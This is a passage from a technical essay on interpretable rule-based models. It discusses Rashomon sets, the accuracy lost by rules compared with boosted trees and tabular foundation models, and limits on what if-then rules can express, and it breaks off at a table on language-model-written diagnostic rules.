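| Applicants | Payment rule | Savings rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | default | repay | defaulted |
| 1 | default | repay | repaid |
| 2 | repay | default | defaulted |

Each rule is right about three of the six, so both are 84% accurate. The bank can't choose between them on accuracy, yet its choice decides whether each of these six people gets a loan. Under the payment rule, the bank would refuse the applicant who missed a payment but went on to repay. It could truthfully give the missed payment as its reason, without mentioning that an equally accurate rule would have approved the loan.

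Weighting errors by how bad they are can break the tie. On these six people, the payment rule misses two defaults and turns away one good customer, while the savings rule misses three defaults and turns away no good customers. If a missed default is five times as bad as turning away a good customer, the payment rule is better, with a weighted error of 11 against 15 for the savings rule. If turning away a good customer is instead twice as bad as a missed default, the savings rule is better, with 3 against 4.

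### Defining the Rashomon set

The Rashomon set generalises this example to every model that does about as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* defines the set as:

*R*(ε) = all models *h* in *H* for which *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε

Here *H* is the kind of model allowed, *L*(*h*) is the share of cases that model *h* gets wrong, *h*\* is the best model and ε (epsilon) is the margin. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use a percentage margin instead, and apply it to a score that includes the length penalty:

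score of tree ≤ (1 + ε) × score of best tree

If the best model is wrong about 33% of cases and ε is 0.01, then, ignoring the penalty, the first definition admits models with an error rate of up to 34%, while the second admits only those up to 33.33%. The number of good models therefore depends on the kind of model, the penalty and the margin chosen.

Two measures describe how much the choice of model within the set matters. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one good model than from the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single good model replaced the best one. Both are 6% if the bank's set consists of its two rules. For short rule lists on the COMPAS data, where a good list was at most one percentage point less accurate than the best, ambiguity was 29% and discrepancy 11%.

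With a wider margin, lists can differ much more. *Computing the Collection of Good Models* compares one that is right 62.5% of the time:

1. IF any juvenile felonies AND the current charge is a felony THEN predict arrest
2. ELSE IF no juvenile misdemeanours AND more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest
3. ELSE predict no arrest

with one that is right 60.9% of the time:

1. IF male AND any juvenile crimes THEN predict arrest
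2. ELSE IF aged 18 to 20 AND no prior offences THEN predict arrest
3. ELSE predict no arrest

The two lists disagree about 32.5% of people. One of them must be right in each case, so out of every 100 people, only the first list is right for roughly 17 and only the second is right for roughly 15.

Both lists also have a strange flaw, in that a worse record can change the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". Under the first, a person with ten prior offences and no juvenile felonies gets "arrest", but adding a juvenile misdemeanour changes this to "no arrest". Under the second, a 19-year-old woman gets "arrest" if she has no prior offences and "no arrest" if she has one. A judge could quickly spot either problem, although neither shows up in the accuracy figures.

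### Rules that match a forest without having seen it

Mahya and Fürnkranz ran into the same problem in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* when they compared rules that JRip learned directly from the data with rules that GLocalX extracted from a random forest.

They trained the forest on 60% of each dataset. For another 20%, LORE wrote a rule to explain each of the forest's predictions. GLocalX then joined similar rules that agreed, which made them broader, and narrowed rules that conflicted. JRip learned from the same 80% of the data. The last 20% served as the test:

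| Dataset | GLocalX accuracy | GLocalX fidelity | JRip accuracy | JRip fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 76.2% | 94.2% | 83.9% | 95.7% |
| German credit | 70.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 80.9% |
| NHANES I (deaths) | 78.8% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| COMPAS | 75.6% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% |

JRip matched the forest slightly better on all four datasets and was more accurate. The paper gives rule counts only for the census data, where JRip had 28 rules and GLocalX 10. GLocalX's count depends heavily on a setting that controls how many weak rules it drops. Across five values of that setting, it produced between 2 and 96 rules, with fidelity between 85.6% and 94.2%. With 26 rules, about as many as JRip, its fidelity was 92.9%.

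JRip's lead over GLocalX may be partly due to learning from four times as many cases. The forest itself may also have been a poor model. JRip's rules disagreed with it on 4.3% of people in the census data, so their accuracy can't differ from the forest's by more than 4.3 points, which means the forest's accuracy was at least 79.6%. By the same reasoning, GLocalX's results mean it was at most 82.0%. If both sets of figures come from the same test cases, JRip's rules were more accurate than the forest they were supposed to explain.

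More importantly, the rules were very different. One GLocalX rule predicts a high income for people aged 46 or over with capital gains of *at most* 6,808. One JRip rule predicts it for married people with capital gains of *at least* 5,178. Someone who read only the GLocalX rule might think that low capital gains are a sign of a high income, which is the opposite of what the JRip rule suggests.

Neither rule set can therefore count as the definitive explanation of the forest. JRip's rules had higher fidelity than GLocalX's even though JRip had no access to the forest, so GLocalX's fidelity is not evidence that its rules describe how the forest works. Agreement with the forest also does not show that either set correctly explains why some people earn more.

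Mahya and Fürnkranz found much the same with methods that give weights to variables. They compared GA2M, a readable model that adds up the effects of single variables and pairs of variables, with MAPLE, a post-hoc method. The two methods differed widely on how much marital status mattered. They write that GA2M had higher accuracy and fidelity on all six datasets, but in their table MAPLE was more accurate on credit card fraud and had higher fidelity on the bank marketing data.

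### How programs find all the good models

Xin and colleagues wrote TreeFARMS, the first program to list every good tree of limited size. It discards partial trees the way CORELS discards the openings of rule lists, but it compares them with the edge of the margin instead of the best score. Suppose the best tree scores 0.350 and the margin is 2%, so any tree that scores up to 0.357 is good enough. A partial tree that can't score below 0.355 can't become the best tree, but TreeFARMS keeps it because it could still become a good one. The program discards a partial tree that can't score below 0.360, along with every tree that could grow from it.

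On the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a margin of 15%, there were about a trillion good trees, too many to hold in memory individually. TreeFARMS can store groups of trees with equal scores compactly and draw random trees from the whole set. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) instead list the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the best thousand or million. Their program was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

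PRAXIS is faster still, but approximate. At each possible split, it quickly completes the tree with a simpler method and drops the split if the completed tree falls outside the margin. PRAXIS can miss good trees when the simpler method does badly, but on every dataset where Heile and colleagues could check, it found over 98% of the good trees on average. On their version of the COMPAS data, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for SORTeD and 65 seconds for TreeFARMS.

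The builder must choose cut points before running those programs. ArborEnum can use every cut point, but its exact search of the census data took about 39 hours. Its fastest approximation took four minutes.

Rule sets are harder to list because they have less structure for a program to exploit. Ciaperoni and colleagues list all the good ones in small cases and estimate their number by sampling in larger ones. Their program picks a random group of candidate rules and keeps only the rule sets that contain, for example, an odd number of rules from that group. Each test removes about half of the rule sets. If 40 good ones remain after ten tests, the full number is about 40 × 2¹⁰, or 40,960. On a small credit problem, the method estimated 2,810 good rule sets when the true number was 2,807. They used their methods on collections of up to 100 million rule sets.

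The reported sizes for COMPAS show how much depends on the definition:

| Kind of model | What counted as good | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists with up to two rules and a fallback | Error rate within 15 points of the best | 23,354 |
| Rule sets from a fixed menu | Score below a chosen limit | 1,409 and 2,003 in two tests |
| Decision trees | Score within 15% of the best | About 1,000,000,000,000 |

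Some of the models counted as "good" predict poorly. CORELS was right about 66% of the time, so a margin of 15 points would include lists that are right only 51% of the time, which is worse than predicting "no arrest" for everybody. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe a collection of COMPAS rule sets as similar in accuracy, but the sets range from 56% to 65%, and always predicting "no arrest" would score about 55% on their data. The ambiguity of 29% at a one-point margin is much better evidence that the choice of model matters.

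A more familiar way to look for alternatives is to retrain a model on random resamples of the data. Heile's team ran this method for as long as PRAXIS on four large problems, and it found few or none of the good trees. So a builder who retrains a few times and keeps getting similar rules can't conclude that no other good rules exist.

### Arbitrary, or open to choice?

One could conclude from this that a single rule model is arbitrary, and making the model readable doesn't remove that objection. In the bank example, the applicant who missed a payment but later repaid could fairly ask why the bank didn't use the savings rule, and "our program returned the other one" is a poor answer.

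In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) see the same fact as an opportunity. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see its flaws. Normally a programmer then has to turn each complaint into a new constraint and run the search again. If all the good models are listed, users can look for one without the flaw. The interactive tool TimberTrek lets users do this with the 1,365 best COMPAS trees in one collection. A judge could use such a tool to reject any tree in which an extra offence lowers the predicted risk.

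Users can also look for fairer models. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees for a problem and measured the gap between two groups in how often each tree correctly identified positive cases. They could then show which trees offered the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. But the smallest gap among ten million trees may be partly due to chance, so users should check it again on new people. Users also have to choose a measure of fairness. Ciaperoni and colleagues used four, and a rule set can do well on one and badly on another.

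It is also unclear how many models people can choose between in practice. Rudin and colleagues believe people can easily explore hundreds of millions if software organises them well, whereas Arslan and colleagues consider more than a million trees impractical for real analysis.

The whole set also helps in finding out which variables matter. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time in credit data from the scoring company FICO. Scrambling an outside risk estimate raised the loss, a measure of error, by 18% for boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression. The two models were about equally accurate, so neither alone shows which variable is more important for predicting default.

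Xin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest importance of a variable across all good trees. Every good tree depends on the variable if its lowest importance is high, and none does if its highest is low. Often a smaller collection of trees is enough to identify the most important variables. Arslan's team compared the top five variables according to the best 10,000 trees with those from smaller groups. The overlap was at least 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) on 26 of 29 datasets with the best 100 trees, and on 19 with only the best tree.

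Which reading fits a particular model depends on whether somebody chose the model deliberately and can defend the choice. If a bank compares the good models, picks one and publishes its reasons, applicants can argue with those reasons. Better alternatives don't help anyone if the bank just uses whatever model the program returns.

### Choices that others can check

The finished rules display some of the builder's choices and hide others:

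| Choice | What the rules show |
|---|---|
| Variables | Those used, but not those left out or never recorded |
| Ranges | The cut points used, but not the alternatives |
| Length penalty | Nothing |
| Cost of each error | Nothing |
| Program and menu of candidate rules | Nothing |
| Random split | Nothing |
| Choice between equally good models | Nothing |

The visible choices are easy to challenge. Anyone who reads "income below 20,000" can ask why the cutoff isn't 18,000. Others can check the hidden choices only if the builder publishes the settings, the random seed, the options the algorithm could choose from and, where privacy allows, the data. Another analyst can then change one choice at a time and count how many people get a different prediction. Publishing a list of the other good models would save much of that work.

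Even a complete set of files does not show some of the builder's choices. A builder may have tried twenty penalties and kept only the one that gave the most convenient rules. Other decisions were made before the builder started. The COMPAS data, for example, record new arrests rather than new crimes, and no setting in CORELS or JRip can correct for police who arrest some people more readily than others.

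## What rules cost in accuracy

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that this is generally untrue of tabular data with noisy outcomes, where she finds that models short enough to fit on an index card do about as well as complicated ones. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate for images and language.

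Rudin thinks Breiman judged simple models by weak examples, namely linear models and trees from CART, a program Breiman co-wrote in 1984. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. CART, like RIPPER, builds its model one step at a time and can miss a better model.

Rudin and colleagues' main example is the FICO credit data, on which they trained seven kinds of model to predict loan default from 23 variables. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, were right 72.3% of the time. A readable model that adds up several small risk scores did best, at 73.8%. A single tree with seven leaves, equivalent to seven rules, was right about 72% of the time. Results varied by about two points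 between test samples, so using rules caused no measurable loss of accuracy on these data.

### Why noise can favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why this happens. Noise here means randomness in outcomes, so two people with identical records can have different ones.

Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of cases and a short rule list is wrong about 16%. Now flip each recorded outcome with a probability of 20%. A model whose error rate was *e* now has an error rate of:

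*e* × 0.8 + (1 − *e*) × 0.2

The measured error rate is 26% for the complex model and 29.6% for the rule list, so the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3.6. The gap also becomes harder to measure, because with 500 test cases the typical random error in the complex model's measured error rate grows from 1.3 points to 2.0.

The theory itself has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. For an error rate *e* the variance is *e*(1 − *e*), which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the complex model above.
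2. Higher variance makes the error rate on the training data a worse guide to the error rate on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this by testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share are close to the best, so an even simpler one may be good enough.

For step 2, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies:

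*L* − *L̂* ≤ (2/3*n*) log(|*R*|/δ) + √[(2σ²/*n*) log(|*R*|/δ)]

*L* is the model's true error rate, *L̂* is its error rate on *n* training cases, |*R*| is the number of models in the set, and σ² is the largest variance among them. If σ² alone rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the second term grows by about 46%.

They also tested the steps on real data. Adding noise to four datasets lowered the depth at which CART's trees predicted best. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average as they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes. On 14 datasets, good trees made up a smaller share of all trees as the permitted depth rose from one to seven.

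### What the theory leaves open

The theory is a reason to expect a simpler model to do well, but that model may still be too big to read. If noise lowers the best depth of a tree from 12 to 8, the tree can still have 256 leaves. The conclusion that a short model will also do well depends on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing a proof that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, but that tree may be no easier to read than the set.

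Noise also does less harm as the number of cases, *n*, grows, because *n* is in the denominator of both terms. A bank with ten million loans may be able to learn fine details that a hospital with 500 patients could not tell from chance.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. Their proofs use a measure that counts each error equally, and the result may not hold for measures in which one extreme case can outweigh many others. The proof for trees in step 4 also assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some variables are too uninformative to produce a good model on their own. They consider both conditions typical.

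Rudin and colleagues accept that the argument fails when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise. They point out that this is usually the case when someone explains an existing model, because a fixed model's outputs contain no randomness. A bank could therefore find short rules that predict default as well as its neural network does, but no short rules that reproduce the network's decisions.

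A simple model is sometimes enough for clean data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classes are so far apart that almost any method does well.

### Decision trees against boosted trees

The accuracy lost by using rules varies across seven datasets in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). The scores below are macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and gives every outcome equal weight. XGBoost is a boosted-tree program.

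| Dataset | Cases | Decision tree | XGBoost | Gap | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 | 0.601 |
| Adult (census income) | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 | 0.782 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.042 | 0.921 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 | 0.358 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 | 0.476 |
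| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 | 0.224 |

Nobody varied one property of these datasets at a time, so any explanation of the gaps is partly guesswork. The two smallest gaps are for predictions about people's behaviour and income. A few recorded facts can't determine either, so noise probably explains much of the similarity in accuracy. The gesture data have 32 numerical measurements and more than two possible outcomes. A tree that checks one number at a time needs many splits to follow a pattern that depends on several numbers together. Covertype has over half a million cases, enough for XGBoost to learn details that would be unreliable in a small dataset.

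According to Semenova and colleagues, the car data have little noise. All the variables are categorical, which suits rules well, yet the tree scored 0.932. On the credit data, logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost, so most of the tree's disadvantage there came from using a tree rather than from using a readable model. The credit result is less certain than the others because it rests on only 1,000 cases.

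Elhadri and colleagues built their own alternative, XNNTab, which came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and was 0.064 behind on Covertype. They call it fully interpretable because it adds up internal features, each described by a rule. But a neural network computes these features, and the rules are only added afterwards to describe them. One rule for the census data covers just 24% of the cases that strongly activate the feature it describes. The small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that rules could predict equally well.

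### Readable models that are not rules

An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(income) + *f*₃(savings) + …

Anyone can see from the curve for age how the score changes between ages 20 and 60, but the model contains no if-then rules. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version that, like GA2M, can also include pairs of variables.

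*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 readable methods on 216 datasets. Nine predict quantities and seven predict one of two outcomes; the paper counts 16 methods because four do both. The only rule-like methods are ordinary decision trees, limited to six levels, and GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree. The study shows how trees compare with other readable models, but it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, because it includes no opaque models of the kind that usually lead benchmarks.

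EBM ranked first on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. Symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), another additive model, and a regression with squared and multiplied terms came next. Decision trees were in the bottom group with plain linear models, so they were less accurate on these tasks than several other readable models.

The methods had no stable ranking on the 79 datasets with two possible outcomes. EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from a dataset's properties, such as its size and the overlap between outcomes. This worked when the outcome was a quantity but not when there were two possible outcomes, so an analyst with a two-outcome problem has to try several methods.

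GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees. Its trees were much smaller, but ordinary trees predicted slightly better. The score that defines the Rashomon set penalises size, so a tree can fall outside the set by being too large. This could explain why CART rarely produces a tree in the set, a finding that Rudin and colleagues cite, even though ordinary trees predicted well here. The longer search probably reduces tree size more than it improves accuracy.

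### Tabular foundation models raise the bar

Tabular foundation models have replaced XGBoost as the strongest opaque models to compare rules with. These are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table of past cases, they can predict further cases without any training on that table.

In 2025, *TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark, still ranked boosted trees among the strong contenders. By 2026, according to *TabICLv2*, foundation models had "dethroned" them. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that, in a single pass, beats tuned versions of earlier models on TabArena's 51 datasets. A version that spends more time on each prediction did better still, leading every model from outside its family by over 200 Elo points and a complex combination of models, tuned for four hours, by over 100. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 200-point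 lead means winning on about 76% of datasets.

Ratings like these measure how often a model wins, not by how much. In the leaderboard published in *TabAbax* (2026), the best entry for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, is 220 points above the best linear model, which would still beat it on about 22% of datasets. TabArena can't show how far behind rules are, because the methods listed in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) include EBM and logistic regression but no single decision tree or rule learner.

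Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report average accuracy, which is easier to interpret:

| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
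| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

EBM was at most 2 points behind CatBoost, and slightly ahead of it on BeyondArena, but it trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. An organisation that chooses a readable model now gives up more accuracy, even though readable models haven't become worse. EBM trailed TabICLv2 by more when predicting quantities, with a typical error about 25% larger across 119 datasets.

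Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per dataset, so the gap may be different with more data. Because the averages mix noisy and clean datasets, they don't refute Rudin's claim about noisy ones, but they do make it risky to assume that a readable model will match the best opaque one on a typical tabular dataset.

To make foundation models easier to inspect, Eisenberg's team uses one, TabICLv2, to pick out similar past cases, then fits a linear formula that makes the prediction. The formula was only 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2 itself. But it doesn't show why TabICLv2 treated those cases as similar, and a variable with a weight of zero may still have affected the choice of cases.

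*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) instead proposes making each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes, so a doctor could look up the patients who counted most. Neither approach produces rules. The paper reports no loss of accuracy compared with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In a later comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, the better of two versions of the method scored 0.5 to 4.6 points below TabICLv2.

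### What yes-or-no conditions lose

Most rules turn numbers into yes-or-no conditions. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured the effect of this on four financial datasets. They began with an equation that multiplies a customer's figures together, each raised to some power, and simplified it in four ways:

- The pruned equation drops the variables that matter least.
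- The directional rule keeps only whether each remaining variable raises or lowers the risk.
- The scorecard replaces each number with a condition, such as "total payment low", worth one to five points.
- The tally counts how many conditions hold.

The scores below summarise how many of a model's alarms are correct as it catches more of the true cases. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of true cases in the data:

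| Dataset | Random | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Dropping variables barely reduced accuracy. On the loan data, one version of the equation went from 42 variables to seven. Turning the numbers into conditions reduced accuracy far more, because a condition treats someone just above a cutoff the same as someone far above it.

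This result overstates how much accuracy a good rule model would lose. Lumadjeng and colleagues put every cutoff at the median to isolate the effect of using conditions at all. Only 0.17% of the card payments were fraudulent, so a condition that half of all payments meet is unlikely to single out the fraudulent ones. A program like CORELS or RIPPER would have chosen among different cutoffs and combinations of conditions.

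The directional rule did better because it still uses the exact numbers. It reads like an ordinary rule ("predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low…"), but the computer multiplies and divides the customer's figures. A reader can't apply it without knowing the calculation and the threshold.

In a survey of 36 people, respondents found all three simplified forms easier to understand than the pruned equation. Those who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule for practical use in 57% of their answers, while AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally in 72% of theirs. Respondents did not see how accurate the forms were, so the survey doesn't measure how much accuracy people would give up for readability.

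### Rules that imitate a neural network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tried to get better rules by copying a small neural network. Their program starts with 100 rule sets and combines and alters them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree most often with the network. For comparison, a program called EVOTER evolved rules the same way but from the real outcomes.

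The researchers used three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients with typical measurements, setting aside the most extreme 5%, 10% or 20%, which gave nine tests. On new patients with typical measurements, the network was more accurate than NeuroRule in eight of the nine tests, by up to 5.3 percentage points. On the extreme patients, NeuroRule was more accurate in seven of the nine, once by 15 percentage points (90.9% against 75.9%).

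Simple rules may therefore hold up better than a network on unusual patients, but they won't under every kind of shift in the data. Billa and colleagues tested models on values from a part of the range missing from the training data, and decision trees fell in the ranking. A tree normally predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of those outcomes.

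The first rule sets were too long to be very useful, averaging 39 to 197 conditions. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets, NeuroRule's averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. Accuracy on typical patients changed by between −0.8 and +2.3 points, so most of the extra conditions had not improved it.

Copying the network was less useful than the study suggests. NeuroRule usually beat EVOTER when length didn't matter, but when both programs had to keep their rules short, NeuroRule did better in only eight of 18 comparisons. A hospital with the original data could have learned equally good short rules without a network. Without those data, NeuroRule can still learn from the network's answers to made-up patients, but this lowered its accuracy on typical patients by 0.7 to 7.5 points. The networks were also small and used standard settings, so the study doesn't show how the rules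 would compare with a strong opaque model.

### Where the cost is small and where it is large

Rules are most likely to lose almost no accuracy when the outcome is noisy and has only two possible values, and each column has a clear meaning. Reoffending and loan default are the best-supported examples, and Rudin and colleagues expect the same for many healthcare predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. Rules can also do well on clean categorical data, like the car data.

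Rules are likely to be much less accurate when a combination of many measurements closely determines the outcome, as with gestures, or when the model has to predict a quantity. For images and ordinary language, nobody has shown that short rules over pixels or words are nearly as accurate as neural networks. Even Rudin and colleagues would allow an opaque model where it is always right, and they give finding lesions in medical images as an example.

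In between, an organisation has to measure on its own data how much accuracy it would lose by using rules. Rudin and colleagues recommend training opaque models first to set a target, then trying to match it with modern readable methods. The opaque models should now include a tabular foundation model. The readable models should include an additive model as well as rules, because if the additive model reaches the target and the rules don't, the organisation can keep both accuracy and readability.

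## What if-then rules can and cannot express

Rules lose some accuracy because of their if-then form. A pattern that is easy to describe can still take hundreds of rules to express. Images and ordinary language are hard to handle with rules for a different reason. A rule about a cloudy patch on a lung can't be applied until a person or program has decided whether the patch is there.

### Patterns that take many rules

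Rules can express any prediction that depends on a finite number of yes-or-no facts. At worst, this takes one rule for each combination of facts. A decision tree that tests every fact can do the same, as *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) points out. But *n* facts have 2ⁿ combinations, so 11 facts have 2,048.

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who have at least six of 11 risk factors. Each rule must require at least six factors, or it would also flag somebody with only five. A patient with exactly six factors therefore needs a rule that names those six, and the number of such groups is:

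11! / (6! × 5!) = 462

A decision tree needs at least 924 paths. Its paths to "flag" form a rule set for flagging, and its paths to "don't flag" form a rule set for not flagging, which also takes 462 rules. A score can express the policy in one line by counting the risk factors and flagging the patient if there are six or more.

Some patterns are even harder to express as if-then rules. If the hospital flagged patients with an odd number of risk factors, changing any one fact would reverse the answer. Each rule would have to mention every fact, so it would cover only one combination. Half of all combinations have an odd number of risk factors, so n facts would require 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, or 1,024 for 11 facts and over half a million for 20. Hardly any real policy works like this, but many medical checklists count symptoms.

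Numbers cause trouble too. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt is greater than their savings. On a graph of debt against savings, the boundary is a diagonal line, but a condition such as "debt above 5,000" can only draw a line parallel to one of the axes. Rules of this kind turn the diagonal into a staircase:

- IF debt above 2,500 AND savings below 2,500 THEN refuse
- IF debt above 5,000 AND savings below 5,000 THEN refuse
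- IF debt above 7,500 AND savings below 7,500 THEN refuse

The rules misclassify an applicant with a debt of 4,000 and savings of 3,000, who falls between the steps. If debts and savings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10,000, *k* evenly spaced rules misclassify 1/(2(*k* + 1)) of applicants. Three rules misclassify about 12.5% of them, and reducing the error to 1% takes 49 rules. A single rule is enough if the builder allows the condition "debt above savings".

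The length of a rule model depends on the quantities its conditions can use as well as on the pattern it describes. Using counts and differences can make a model shorter, but most rule-learning programs test one variable at a time, so the builder has to think of the count or difference beforehand.

### What order adds

Putting rules in order also makes them more expressive. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, compared rule lists with other forms that have the same limit, *k*, on the number of conditions in a rule. Rule lists can express everything that unordered rules for either outcome can, everything that trees of depth *k* can, and some patterns that none of these can. Here is a list with one condition per rule:

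1. IF missed a payment THEN refuse
2. ELSE IF high income THEN approve
3. ELSE IF high savings THEN approve
4. ELSE refuse

If the rules were unordered, the "high income" rule would approve people who had missed a payment, so each approval rule would need a second condition, "no missed payment". Rivest describes a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first and the later rules don't have to repeat them.

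In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) gave a counterexample to one step in Rivest's proof, then proved a stronger theorem that implies Rivest's result.

According to inequalities in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020), the shortest ordered rule list has no more lines than the shortest unordered set with a fallback, or than the smallest tree has paths. But ordering the rules doesn't make every pattern short. In a list for the six-of-11 policy, the first rule must guarantee the outcome for everyone it covers, so it must require at least six factors to be present or at least six to be absent.

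Rivest also showed that a program can learn such lists without searching through every possible one. The program finds a rule with up to *k* conditions where all the cases it covers have the same outcome, adds the rule to the list, deletes those cases and repeats. If some list fits all the cases, an early choice can't stop the program from finding one, because that list also fits whichever cases are left.

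*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the time needed as *n*^O(*k*), where *n* is the number of yes-or-no facts and *k* is the most conditions a rule can have. The time therefore rises steeply as rules are allowed more conditions. With 100 facts, there are about 1.3 million possible rules with up to three conditions and about 79 billion with up to six. The method also assumes that some list fits the data perfectly, which is rarely true for loans or arrests, and finding the shortest list that fits is NP-hard.

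### When the conditions need a model of their own

All of this assumes that the data already contains the facts a rule needs to test. A table of loans has a column for income, but an image, as Guidotti and colleagues define it, is a grid of numbers, one for each row, column and colour channel. A rule could test whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 of a medical image is dark, but if the patient stands slightly to the left, that pixel shows a different part of the body. Sound has the same problem, since a recording that starts a tenth of a second later has different numbers at every position.

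Words give an if-then rule something exact to test, but matching words is not the same as recognising what a message means. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spam rule that applies when a message contains the word "prize" and has a file attached. A computer can check this exactly and will always get the same answer for the same message. But the rule misses "you have won a car", and it flags a colleague's email about a prize-giving with the programme attached.

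People would rather write rules about what an image shows or what a message means, such as "IF the X-ray shows a cloudy patch AND the patient has a fever THEN suspect pneumonia". A person or a program must first decide whether the X-ray shows a cloudy patch. If a neural network does this, the rule gives an exact account of only the last step, and how the network judged the X-ray remains opaque.

Rules can still help when a neural network judges their conditions. A doctor can look at the X-ray and dispute the network's finding of a "cloudy patch", and the hospital can test the network on that one question. But if a rule has three conditions and a network judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. A readable name can also hide a bad reason. Some infection detectors relied on markers at the edge of the X-ray, and a network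 that did this could still report "cloudy patch". Rules over a network's internal features have the same problem, because the names given to those features may not match what they detect.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model can write rules that later run without it. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (MHL), Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one write diagnostic programs in the programming language Python, using tables of patient data:

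1. A statistical summary describes each variable in the training data and its link to the outcome.
2. The language model sees the variable names and the task, and suggests how each variable should matter, why, and where to put a cutoff.
3. The model combines both sources into a first program, with a comment on each branch giving the reason for it.
4. It then sees some of the training cases that the program got wrong, including cases that the previous version got right, and makes a small change, such as moving one or two thresholds.
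5. After several rounds, the version that did best on separate validation cases becomes the final program.

The program can branch like a tree or add up points, so it could express the six-of-11 policy briefly. Xu and colleagues tested MHL on predicting depression from blood measurements and on a critical care task. Half the test patients were positive cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. LightGBM is a boosted-tree program:

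| Task | Training cases | MHL | CORELS | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
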